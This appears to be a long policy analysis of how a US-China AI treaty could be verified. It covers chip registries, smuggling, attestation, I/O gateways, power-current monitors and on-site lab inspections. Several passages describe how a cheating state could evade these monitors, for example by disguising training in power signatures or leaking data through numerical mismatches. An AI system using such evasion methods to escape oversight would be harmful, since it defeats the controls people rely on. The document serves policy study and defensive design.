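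A supplement to Plan A estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. Alexander's remainder of 1.5 per cent is slightly above the pessimistic end of that range. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although the AI Futures Project's researchers had different intuitions about the problem and remain very uncertain.

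These are forecasts of what a determined government could do with legal powers that nobody has yet used for this purpose. Public information identifies the owners of about 78 per cent of chips. Compulsory disclosure would surely raise that share a lot, but nobody has shown that the share would reach 98.5 per cent.

### What the missing chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might use 40 per cent of them, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand hidden chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They would take about three days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and about 290 days to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

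Ten thousand chips are 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. The table covers larger shares of the same total, treating every chip as an H100 and assuming that all the hidden chips can work together.

| Share of the world's chips | Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 0.5 per cent | 101,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
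| 1.5 per cent | 303,000 | 2.3 hours | 9.5 days |
| 5 per cent | 1 million | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

If governments tracked 98.5 per cent of chips, whoever held the other 1.5 per cent could break MIRI's limit about ten times a day. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips that trained GPT-4 at about 25,000, less than a tenth of the untracked stock, though those chips were older and slower. The untracked stock also keeps growing. Plan A's scenario has some 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 per cent of those would be 3 million.

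Yet the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The two results are compatible, because building superintelligence would take far more than one training run. Researchers have to try thousands of ideas, most of which fail, and the AI systems that help them need chips too. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one two-hundredth of the roughly 100 million used for open AI research, and falls steadily further behind.

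Wear would also slow a project cut off from new chips. One participant in the online discussion of the plan thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, the project would lose most of its hardware long before the decade was over.

The estimate of a decade depends on Plan A slowing the search for better algorithms, because a secret project could copy or discover them. The estimate is also of little use for a treaty like MIRI's, which stops open research. Under such a treaty, a secret project would only have to make progress while everyone else had stopped.

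### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have probably already moved a larger share of the world's chips than Plan A expects governments to lose. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000. If the highest estimate is correct, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

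Chip smugglers' methods are not very sophisticated. A report from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), describes Chinese sellers who used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), American rules already require exporters to trace buyers down the supply chain, but enforcement has gaps where resellers and distributors are involved.

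A treaty would change this problem, because the smugglers are now hiding chips from American officials, while the Chinese authorities may know where many of them are. If China sincerely wanted an agreement, it could offer an amnesty and register the chips. But it could also keep them as a secret reserve, which would already contain hundreds of thousands of chips with no reliable sales records.

### Stockpiles bought before a treaty

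Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips early to keep some AI capacity out of inspectors' reach. Plan A's estimate allows for a year of preparation, but a government that saw the treaty coming three years ahead could buy in smaller batches through more companies and leave fewer signs.

The obvious answer is to start registering new chips before anyone agrees on a treaty. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so reaching Plan A's 200 million in early 2029 would mean roughly doubling the total every year. At that rate, a registry that began today and recorded only new chips would cover half the world's stock after one year and seven-eighths after three. The older, unregistered chips could still do everything in the table above until they wore out, but a cheat could not easily add to them.

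### Military sites

Armed forces are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors count the chips in their most sensitive buildings. Barnett notes that even an honest state would face this problem, because its rival could not confirm that it had nothing to hide.

China's military buys advanced American chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory (2026) concluded this in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* from thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the military published over three years. Civilian buyers can have military ties too. One of the Chinese universities that C4ADS lists as seeking AI chips supplies a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. An agreement that exempted only military bases would therefore leave a lot of room for argument about which buildings qualify.

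Each country could instead keep a fixed number of chips in closed sites, with inspectors counting them at the gate. This would protect the secrets inside, but the number would have to be small, because 50,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. Either country's military would probably consider 50,000 a modest request.

### China's own supply chain

Most plans for tracking new chips rely on a few companies outside China, but Huawei also designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures them there. American officials can pressure TSMC to share its records, but they have no such leverage over SMIC. If China also made enough high-bandwidth memory for itself, foreign memory sales could no longer be used to cross-check how many AI chips its factories make.

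Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. The more realistic danger is that a known factory falsifies its records. Their scheme would require any plant that inspectors could not track to stop production, and China would give up a lot by agreeing to that.

American export controls make it harder to find and count China's chips. CSIS describes the controls as a way to strangle China's supply of compute, and a country under that pressure has good reason to build factories that foreigners can't cut off or inspect. China's published plans are of limited help in counting. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a national goal of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute for 2025, or about 10²⁰ operations a second, but nobody can work out from that total how many chips there are or which buildings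 hold them.

### Training across many small sites

Three hundred thousand chips in one place would draw about 300 megawatts and be easy to find by satellite. A government could divide them among 300 sites that each looked like a hospital or a hotel from above. Training one model across those sites would be harder, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and long-distance connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

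Decentralised training has so far worked only on a small scale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another of Alexander's essays on Plan A, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent the size of a frontier run, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret.

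Specialised chips spread across a few dozen or a few hundred buildings are a more serious worry, and the technique for training one model across separate sites is improving. Google DeepMind has trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to Vucense's *Nvidia H100X secure AI accelerator targets U.S. federal AI*. The model is small by frontier standards, but the connections were also very modest.

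Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or reducing the number of chips it may contain. MIRI's draft already sets that number at 16 H100s, so a cheat would need 625 such clusters to assemble 10,000 chips. Splitting the chips between sites would also force their constant exchanges, which outsiders cannot see inside an ordinary data centre, onto longer cables. Internet companies could watch for this traffic pattern, unless a government carried it on its own fibre network.

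## Checking what data centres run without trusting the other side's hardware

Once inspectors know where a country's chips are, they still have to find out what those chips are doing. A device has to record the work and report on it. The prover, the party that must show it is complying, will not want a device built by its rival near its models, and the verifier, the party that checks, has no reason to trust one built by the prover.

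### Why neither side can trust the other's chips

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, advises researchers to give much lower priority to developing a chip that both governments could examine and trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

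Cankaya assumes that the prover may be a government working with all its companies to hide forbidden work, and that the verifier may be a government hoping to use the monitoring equipment to steal model weights, code and training data.

The verifier has one advantage because a secret cheat has to escape every check. As in the earlier example of two rival states, detection only has to be likely enough, and early enough, to make cheating not worth the risk. If a 20 per cent chance of detection were enough, 23 random checks would provide it, even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of finding the breach.

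### Chips that sign reports of their own work

Some processors can already provide signed evidence of what software they are running, a process called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a report listing the hashes.

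The verifier first sends the chip a fresh random number to include in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier then uses the manufacturer's published certificates to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the hashes in it with those of the approved software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) judges that features built into chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other method. But they require trust in the manufacturer. If the chip comes from Nvidia, China has to believe that the company kept no copy of the chip's keys and that the US government never asked for one. The United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip.

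The owner's physical access to the chips is also a problem. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers built these security features to stop software attacks, and have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack to keep the chips fast. That suits cloud customers who trust the provider not to open the server, but under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating owns the building and can spend years attacking the hardware.

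*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that even a genuine attestation report is evidence only that the specified code ran, not that the code enforced the right policy. Few people can yet use attestation to check which model answered them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Nvidia documents the technology for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers it through the interface customers use.

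A more ambitious version would have the chip count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 security blocks on each chip that let it run only while some of its authorised allowance remains. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software.

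Nobody has a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If a project started today, the chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. This is too late for an agreement signed in 2029, as in Plan A, unless governments are willing to replace their chips early.

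### Monitors attached to existing chips

A separate monitor could reach data centres sooner because it could be installed beside existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a family of such designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A secure processor beside the AI chip takes snapshots of its memory and compares them with the work the operator has declared. It can also control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. The verifier would learn whether the snapshots matched the declared work, but would not see the memory. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it.

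Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari notes that no published work has addressed how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the monitor. The monitor is also a processor, so the two governments would still have to agree on who makes it.

A cruder device would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Chips training a model together must exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot only sends out text. If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, the group would need to send about one megabyte a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a model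 with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take more than two days.

The verifier would only need to inspect the cables and make sure nobody changed them, without seeing any code. This is probably the easiest of the hardware ideas to explain to a sceptical general. But training over slow connections keeps improving, and the device does not limit what the chips do with a finished model, so a group limited to inference could still run AI systems that do forbidden research.

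### Recording what crosses the boundary

A cluster that does secret work has to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would fingerprint everything entering or leaving the cluster. Cankaya's working paper adds a way to check the fingerprints afterwards.

1. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can easily carry a hidden message.
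2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends the verifier only those. The prover keeps the original data.
3. At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The prover must then supply the matching data to a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre.
4. Computers belonging to each side check that the data match the hashes and re-run the declared work.
5. If both sides' computers agree that the work was as declared and broke no rules, the facility reports only that the sample passed.

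This scheme doesn't need a processor that both parties trust. The gateway's output travels through a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has gone out. The splitter has no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

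Random sampling works here as it does for counting chips. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much data the cluster handles.

The weakest point is the re-running. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough for a prover who controlled all the output to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day.

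Software that always performs its calculations in the same order would close most of this gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed, so the problem looks solvable.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave the building. Guards and sensors would have to watch for people carrying drives and for hidden transmitters, which the design does not cover. The design also does not stop forbidden work inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, and they point out that other equipment already processes traffic at that speed. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

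Even an honest prover would fail some checks. A replay that gives the wrong answer might mean the records are false, the chips did something else or a component failed. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened five million and one in a million failed by accident, it would raise five false alarms daily. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and how much more the prover must disclose at each stage. Cankaya leaves most of that procedure open, and it may be harder to negotiate than the hardware.

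Cryptography might one day replace the sealed facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and proofs that every step of a training run used the declared data. A third kind shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and takes no more computation for a long training run than for a short one. Proofs of every step still take a lot of computation, and Cankaya treats them as a second choice until they mature.

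### Accounting for the remaining hours

Re-running a sample of the declared work can confirm that it happened, but the chips may also have done undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, needs about 694,000 chip-hours if the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the verifier has confirmed 6.9 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 300,000 are too few for that run. But if the same amount went unexplained every month, the operator could finish the run in the third month.

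Small gaps in the accounts therefore matter, and a prover could create them by exaggerating how long its permitted work took, so the verifier needs an independent measure of how heavily the chips were used.

### Reading the electric current

An AI chip's electricity use depends on what the chip is doing, and a sensor can measure that use without relying on software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models in training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

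They then trained software to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognisable mainly because each round ends with an update to the model's weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the pattern of the current briefly changes.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, which spread small updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looked for the update step raised this to at least 98 per cent. However, the researchers wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is little evidence of how well the software would detect a new one.

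The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take 139 to 326.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the opposite approach, also on one H200. The verifier records the chip doing permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training in five disguises. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes hidden among permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

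One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but across 100,000 separately monitored chips that rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many alarms at once, but nobody has tested such a rule on a real cluster.

The monitor also depends on the quality of the original recordings. If they leave out some permitted activity, it may raise the alarm almost constantly, which is at least easy to notice. If the prover tampers with them, the monitor may miss hidden training. Kimpson suggests that the verifier witness the recordings, repeat them over several days and sometimes run known training to check that the alarm goes off. This test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of the known training, but monitors with other faults passed.

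Metering a whole building's power use would be less intrusive than putting a probe on every chip. During ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated a data centre running training and inference side by side, and found that an outside meter could detect this pattern and that disguising it would be costly. The simulated result applies only to training in which the chips calculate and pause together.

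Electricity use is a much less accurate measure of the amount of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation inspectors could not rule out even with a perfect power meter. The energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the number format and the data. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, declared work in one common format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while the most energy-efficient hidden work used about 0.51.

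The verifier has to accept any reading that an honest operator might produce, so it must allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation. If the declared work really used 1.10, the difference would pay for (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.1, hidden operations. More declared work gives more cover but leaves less time on the chip. After also allowing for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, the team found that the worst case occurs when declared work fills 42 per cent of capacity. The meter then cannot exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the whole chip could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.)

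That figure is an upper bound, and a real cheat might not be able to reach it, but the team constructed a schedule to match honest energy use that could hide at least 0.41. Further restrictions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, lowered the upper bound to 0.059.

Even an unexplained share of 0.059 is a lot at a large site. If it held for 100,000 H100s, the unexplained capacity would be 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. So a meter seems more useful for showing that training is under way than for proving that very little hidden work took place.

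### Six overlapping layers

Baker and colleagues consider agreements that cover thousands of advanced chips used for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so that an agreement could survive the failure of one or two. The last column of the table pairs each layer's weakness with evidence that does not have that weakness.

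| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Evidence that could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most detailed view of the work | A supplier or owner may have compromised the chip | Taps and sensors from other suppliers |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips | Miss work that stays inside the tapped boundary | Power use, which rises even if no data leave |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Do not rely on the operator's software | Give a loose estimate of hidden work | Re-running declared work to narrow the estimate |
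| Whistleblowers | Need no new technology and can report any kind of breach | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Equipment that works without staff cooperation |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in arms control | People may lie successfully | Technical records to compare with their answers |
| National intelligence | A state can act without its rival's permission | Outsiders struggle to check the findings | Treaty records that both sides can examine |

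If three layers each missed one breach in five and failed independently, together they would miss fewer than one in a hundred. In practice, they would share some weaknesses, because taps, meters and sealed computers all depend on someone controlling access to the building. A prover who bribed the guards might defeat them all at once. None of this equipment can find undeclared sites.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of the equipment until engineers have done much more research, testing and construction. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty needs most, including meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training and built-in enforcement, were the least mature.

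Ansari considered cloud companies' billing and usage records ready to use, but they cover only one provider at a time and miss privately owned clusters. Ansari also considered power monitoring ready for a rough check on large sites, but noted that no published study had yet measured how often it would misclassify other work as AI training. The experiments on electrical current that autumn supplied some early numbers, though only for single chips.

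Field trials have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering company Amodo describes its pilot of network taps and re-computation on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team will try to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and is free to publish failures, which negotiators need to know about. Trials by someone other than Amodo would be useful, because Amodo has a commercial interest in the subject and supplied the H200 for both current experiments.

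A government that wanted an agreement sooner could make up for unfinished technology with more physical access. Scher and Thiergart think this would often work. It would also bring back the trade-off between transparency and security.

### When better monitoring deepens distrust

Daley argues that improving the instruments could make an agreement harder to reach. The same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the prover handed it over. The prover then restricts access, the two sides argue again over how much certainty is enough, and the verifier demands more access.

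If China gave the United States hourly power readings from its largest data centres, American analysts could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when each laboratory starts its major experiments. China might find out and switch to monthly totals. A forbidden run lasting a few days could then go unnoticed in those totals, and senators who had disliked the treaty from the start would point this out. If Washington then asked to install its own meters, the request would look to Beijing like proof that the Americans had been spying all along.

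Advances in AI improve detection but also make it harder to say what a rival could infer from the readings. The prover has to consider future methods too, because the verifier can store today's readings and analyse them again in five years.

These fears have some basis. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from computing equipment to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A probe that can recognise training might therefore also help someone steal the trained model. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* warns that the timing of jobs can reveal a research strategy even when nobody can see the data or the model.

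Daley's remedy is a property called filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the prover should be able to confirm what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they were not supposed to see. The designers would have to state what else could leak, test whether repeated questions or combinations with other data would reveal more, and limit how long anyone keeps the records.

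Cankaya attempts something similar with a sealed facility that releases a verdict and keeps the evidence inside. But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier may choose the questions. A verifier who asked ten times whether a training run exceeded a certain size, changing the threshold each time, could narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

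Recent research on minimal disclosure has tested part of this idea. According to Daley, it demonstrates a method for measuring and reducing leaks in six bounded verification tasks. It does not show that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Tests of this kind also cannot guarantee privacy. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* explains that an auditor can disprove a privacy claim by finding an attack that works, but failing to find one proves little because a better attack may exist. A filter on the official channel also does not limit what intelligence agencies learn through other channels.

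Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. A second proposal is to test the objections before negotiators become attached to them. Independent teams would agree in advance on what a cheat might be able to do, try to defeat the monitors, and publish how uncertain the results were, but not instructions for evasion. The nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

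## Inspectors inside laboratories and research open to rivals

An inspector who can walk into a laboratory, read its code and question its staff doesn't need a tamper-proof chip or a cryptographic proof. Some researchers accept the loss of secrecy in exchange for an early agreement. Plan A goes further by proposing to publish nearly all AI research, which would leave rivals with much less to steal.

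### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, by Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, proposes a scheme called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. They could also read, but not alter, company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security can see.

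Much of the surveillance inspectors would need already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. A company would mainly have to let the inspectors read these records. AI agents could search them and pass anything suspicious to a person.

Suppose the two countries have banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, and an inspector notices that one job has occupied a tenth of a company's chips for a week. The company has labelled the job a medical model. The inspector can read the code, look at the training data, find the messages in which the team discussed the job, and interview the team. If the data turn out to be programming exercises, the inspector has found something a power meter could not have shown. Choussat and Khoja propose that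 inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute.

Inspectors who can see the content of the work can enforce more specific rules than a limit on FLOP. They could restrict how long AI agents work on their own and check that no AI system starts a training run by itself. They could also supervise post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. A treaty might allow post-training for medicine or for resisting misuse but forbid it for general programming.

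A company working with its government could still edit the logs or discuss forbidden work on private phones. However, it would have to keep its code, messages, chip records and employees' answers consistent with each other for months to fool a competent inspector. That seems feasible for a dozen people with a small cluster, but very difficult for a frontier training run.

### How soon inspectors could start

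Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this requires new technology, so it could begin as soon as the two governments wanted it. Joint inspection might then provide several years to develop better equipment. Other researchers agree with parts of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start interviewing AI staff within a year, on neutral ground and with guarantees for the employees' safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel.

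American companies have recently begun letting outsiders in, which gives some idea of how easy inspection is. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. American AI companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

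The idea of inspectors in laboratories is no longer exotic. But OpenAI took two months to go from a promise to partial inspections, even though the evaluators came from organisations it had agreed to work with. Officials sent by Beijing would want to see more and would meet much more resistance.

### What the inspectors would take home

Whole-Lab Inspection gives up most of the secrecy that the hardware designers try to preserve. Chinese inspectors in California would see unpublished results, training methods and plans for the next model. American inspectors in China would see the same things, but the country ahead has more to lose.

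Choussat and Khoja reply that a rival can get most of this anyway. Researchers change employers, publish papers and describe breakthroughs in company chat channels. A state can also bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or tamper with equipment before delivery. If a country raced ahead in secret, its methods would therefore soon leak and its rival would catch up.

The risk of theft is a good reason not to treat today's secrets as safe, but an inspector could learn more than a spy. A spy may miss the important experiment or steal code without understanding it, while an inspector could read the results the next morning and ask the researcher to explain them. Baker and colleagues suggest confining interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions, which would protect some secrets but prevent inspectors from following up on anything unexpected. The ability to follow up is one of the main advantages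 of having a person there.

Military secrets are a harder problem. In the online discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that inspectors would never get into classified sites, and that security agencies would resist giving up their advantage in such an important technology. The reply was that each government would still know roughly where its rival's large sites were, and that refusing to admit inspectors would itself justify sanctions or even sabotage, as it does when a country keeps them out of a nuclear enrichment plant.

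That comparison works better when a strong state is pressing a weaker one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States or China to open their own weapons sites, and neither would likely accept sabotage as the penalty for keeping a military data centre closed. Whole-Lab Inspection could probably cover commercial laboratories, where most frontier AI work now happens, but it would need a separate arrangement for the armed forces, such as a small, fixed allowance of chips.

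### Publishing almost everything

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends what it calls total research transparency and compares it with three alternatives. Its writers, who say they are not security experts, made the leakage estimates themselves and call them very rough.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | New models? |
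|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, almost immediately | About 67 per cent | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and both countries' auditors, with edited reports for the public | About 47 per cent | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | About 14 per cent | Yes |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research to see | None, because there is no new progress | No |

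Even the most open arrangement would not reveal everything, partly because some progress comes from large datasets that would remain closed.

Under total research transparency, companies would still own their data centres, but they could train models and run experiments only at special research sites. A closed database there, which no human could read directly, would hold the model weights and some of the training data. A second database would hold the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, and a public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the site. American and Chinese monitors would check that each company was recording its work properly. The public could also buy computing time at the sites and experiment on the latest models.

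To protect the weights, a research site could send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and users would bid for shares of that capacity. A thief who bought all of it would need 116 days to remove a ten-terabyte model, and would leave a copy of every message in the public archive. A one-terabyte model would take only 12 days, so the limit would have to fall if developers learned to build smaller models. Weights also have to travel over a much faster connection to the separate data centres that serve customers, and that connection would need its own protection.

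### What open research would reveal

Publishing the logs would make it harder to cheat at a registered site. A government planning a forbidden training run might learn how a few overworked auditors operate and disguise the run from them, but it could not easily predict every analysis that thousands of academics, journalists and rival companies might try.

Open research would be much less useful for finding a hidden site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already studies scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the same could be done with public AI research. But a secret project doesn't publish, and it could still read everyone else's work. Access to two-thirds of the world's new algorithms would help it a lot. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures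 Project estimated that, if regulators slow algorithmic progress, a secret project would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts this danger because it considers bad regulation a greater one. The only experts with access to the latest evidence work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. If the evidence were public, anyone could find a mistake in a company's argument that its model was safe, and many more people could work on alignment.

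"Total research transparency would be nice", an essay from Planned Obsolescence, defends the idea from experience. It followed months of work at METR, which evaluates frontier AI, on a report about the risk of companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a handful of METR employees could see and discuss all the material, and when they could talk to other experts, new considerations came up immediately. In the essay, a friend compares the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

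The essay shows how much a cooperative audit can miss, and a foreign government would have more trouble than METR. It is weaker evidence that everything must be public, because inspectors with the access Choussat and Khoja propose could also ask open-ended questions. They could not, however, consult every outside expert about the answers.

Publication could also change what companies choose to build. A company might abandon readable reasoning, which helps people monitor its models, if a more efficient but opaque method would put it ahead. If competitors could copy the method immediately, the company would gain little by developing it. For the same reason, publication weakens the incentive to find useful improvements, which suits a plan designed to keep algorithmic progress slow.

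But nations with better information could still disagree about what to ban. In the scenario, regulators prohibit a practice if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* objects that this is just a well-informed use of force. One of Plan A's authors replied that even openness with case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

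### Who gains power and who loses a lead
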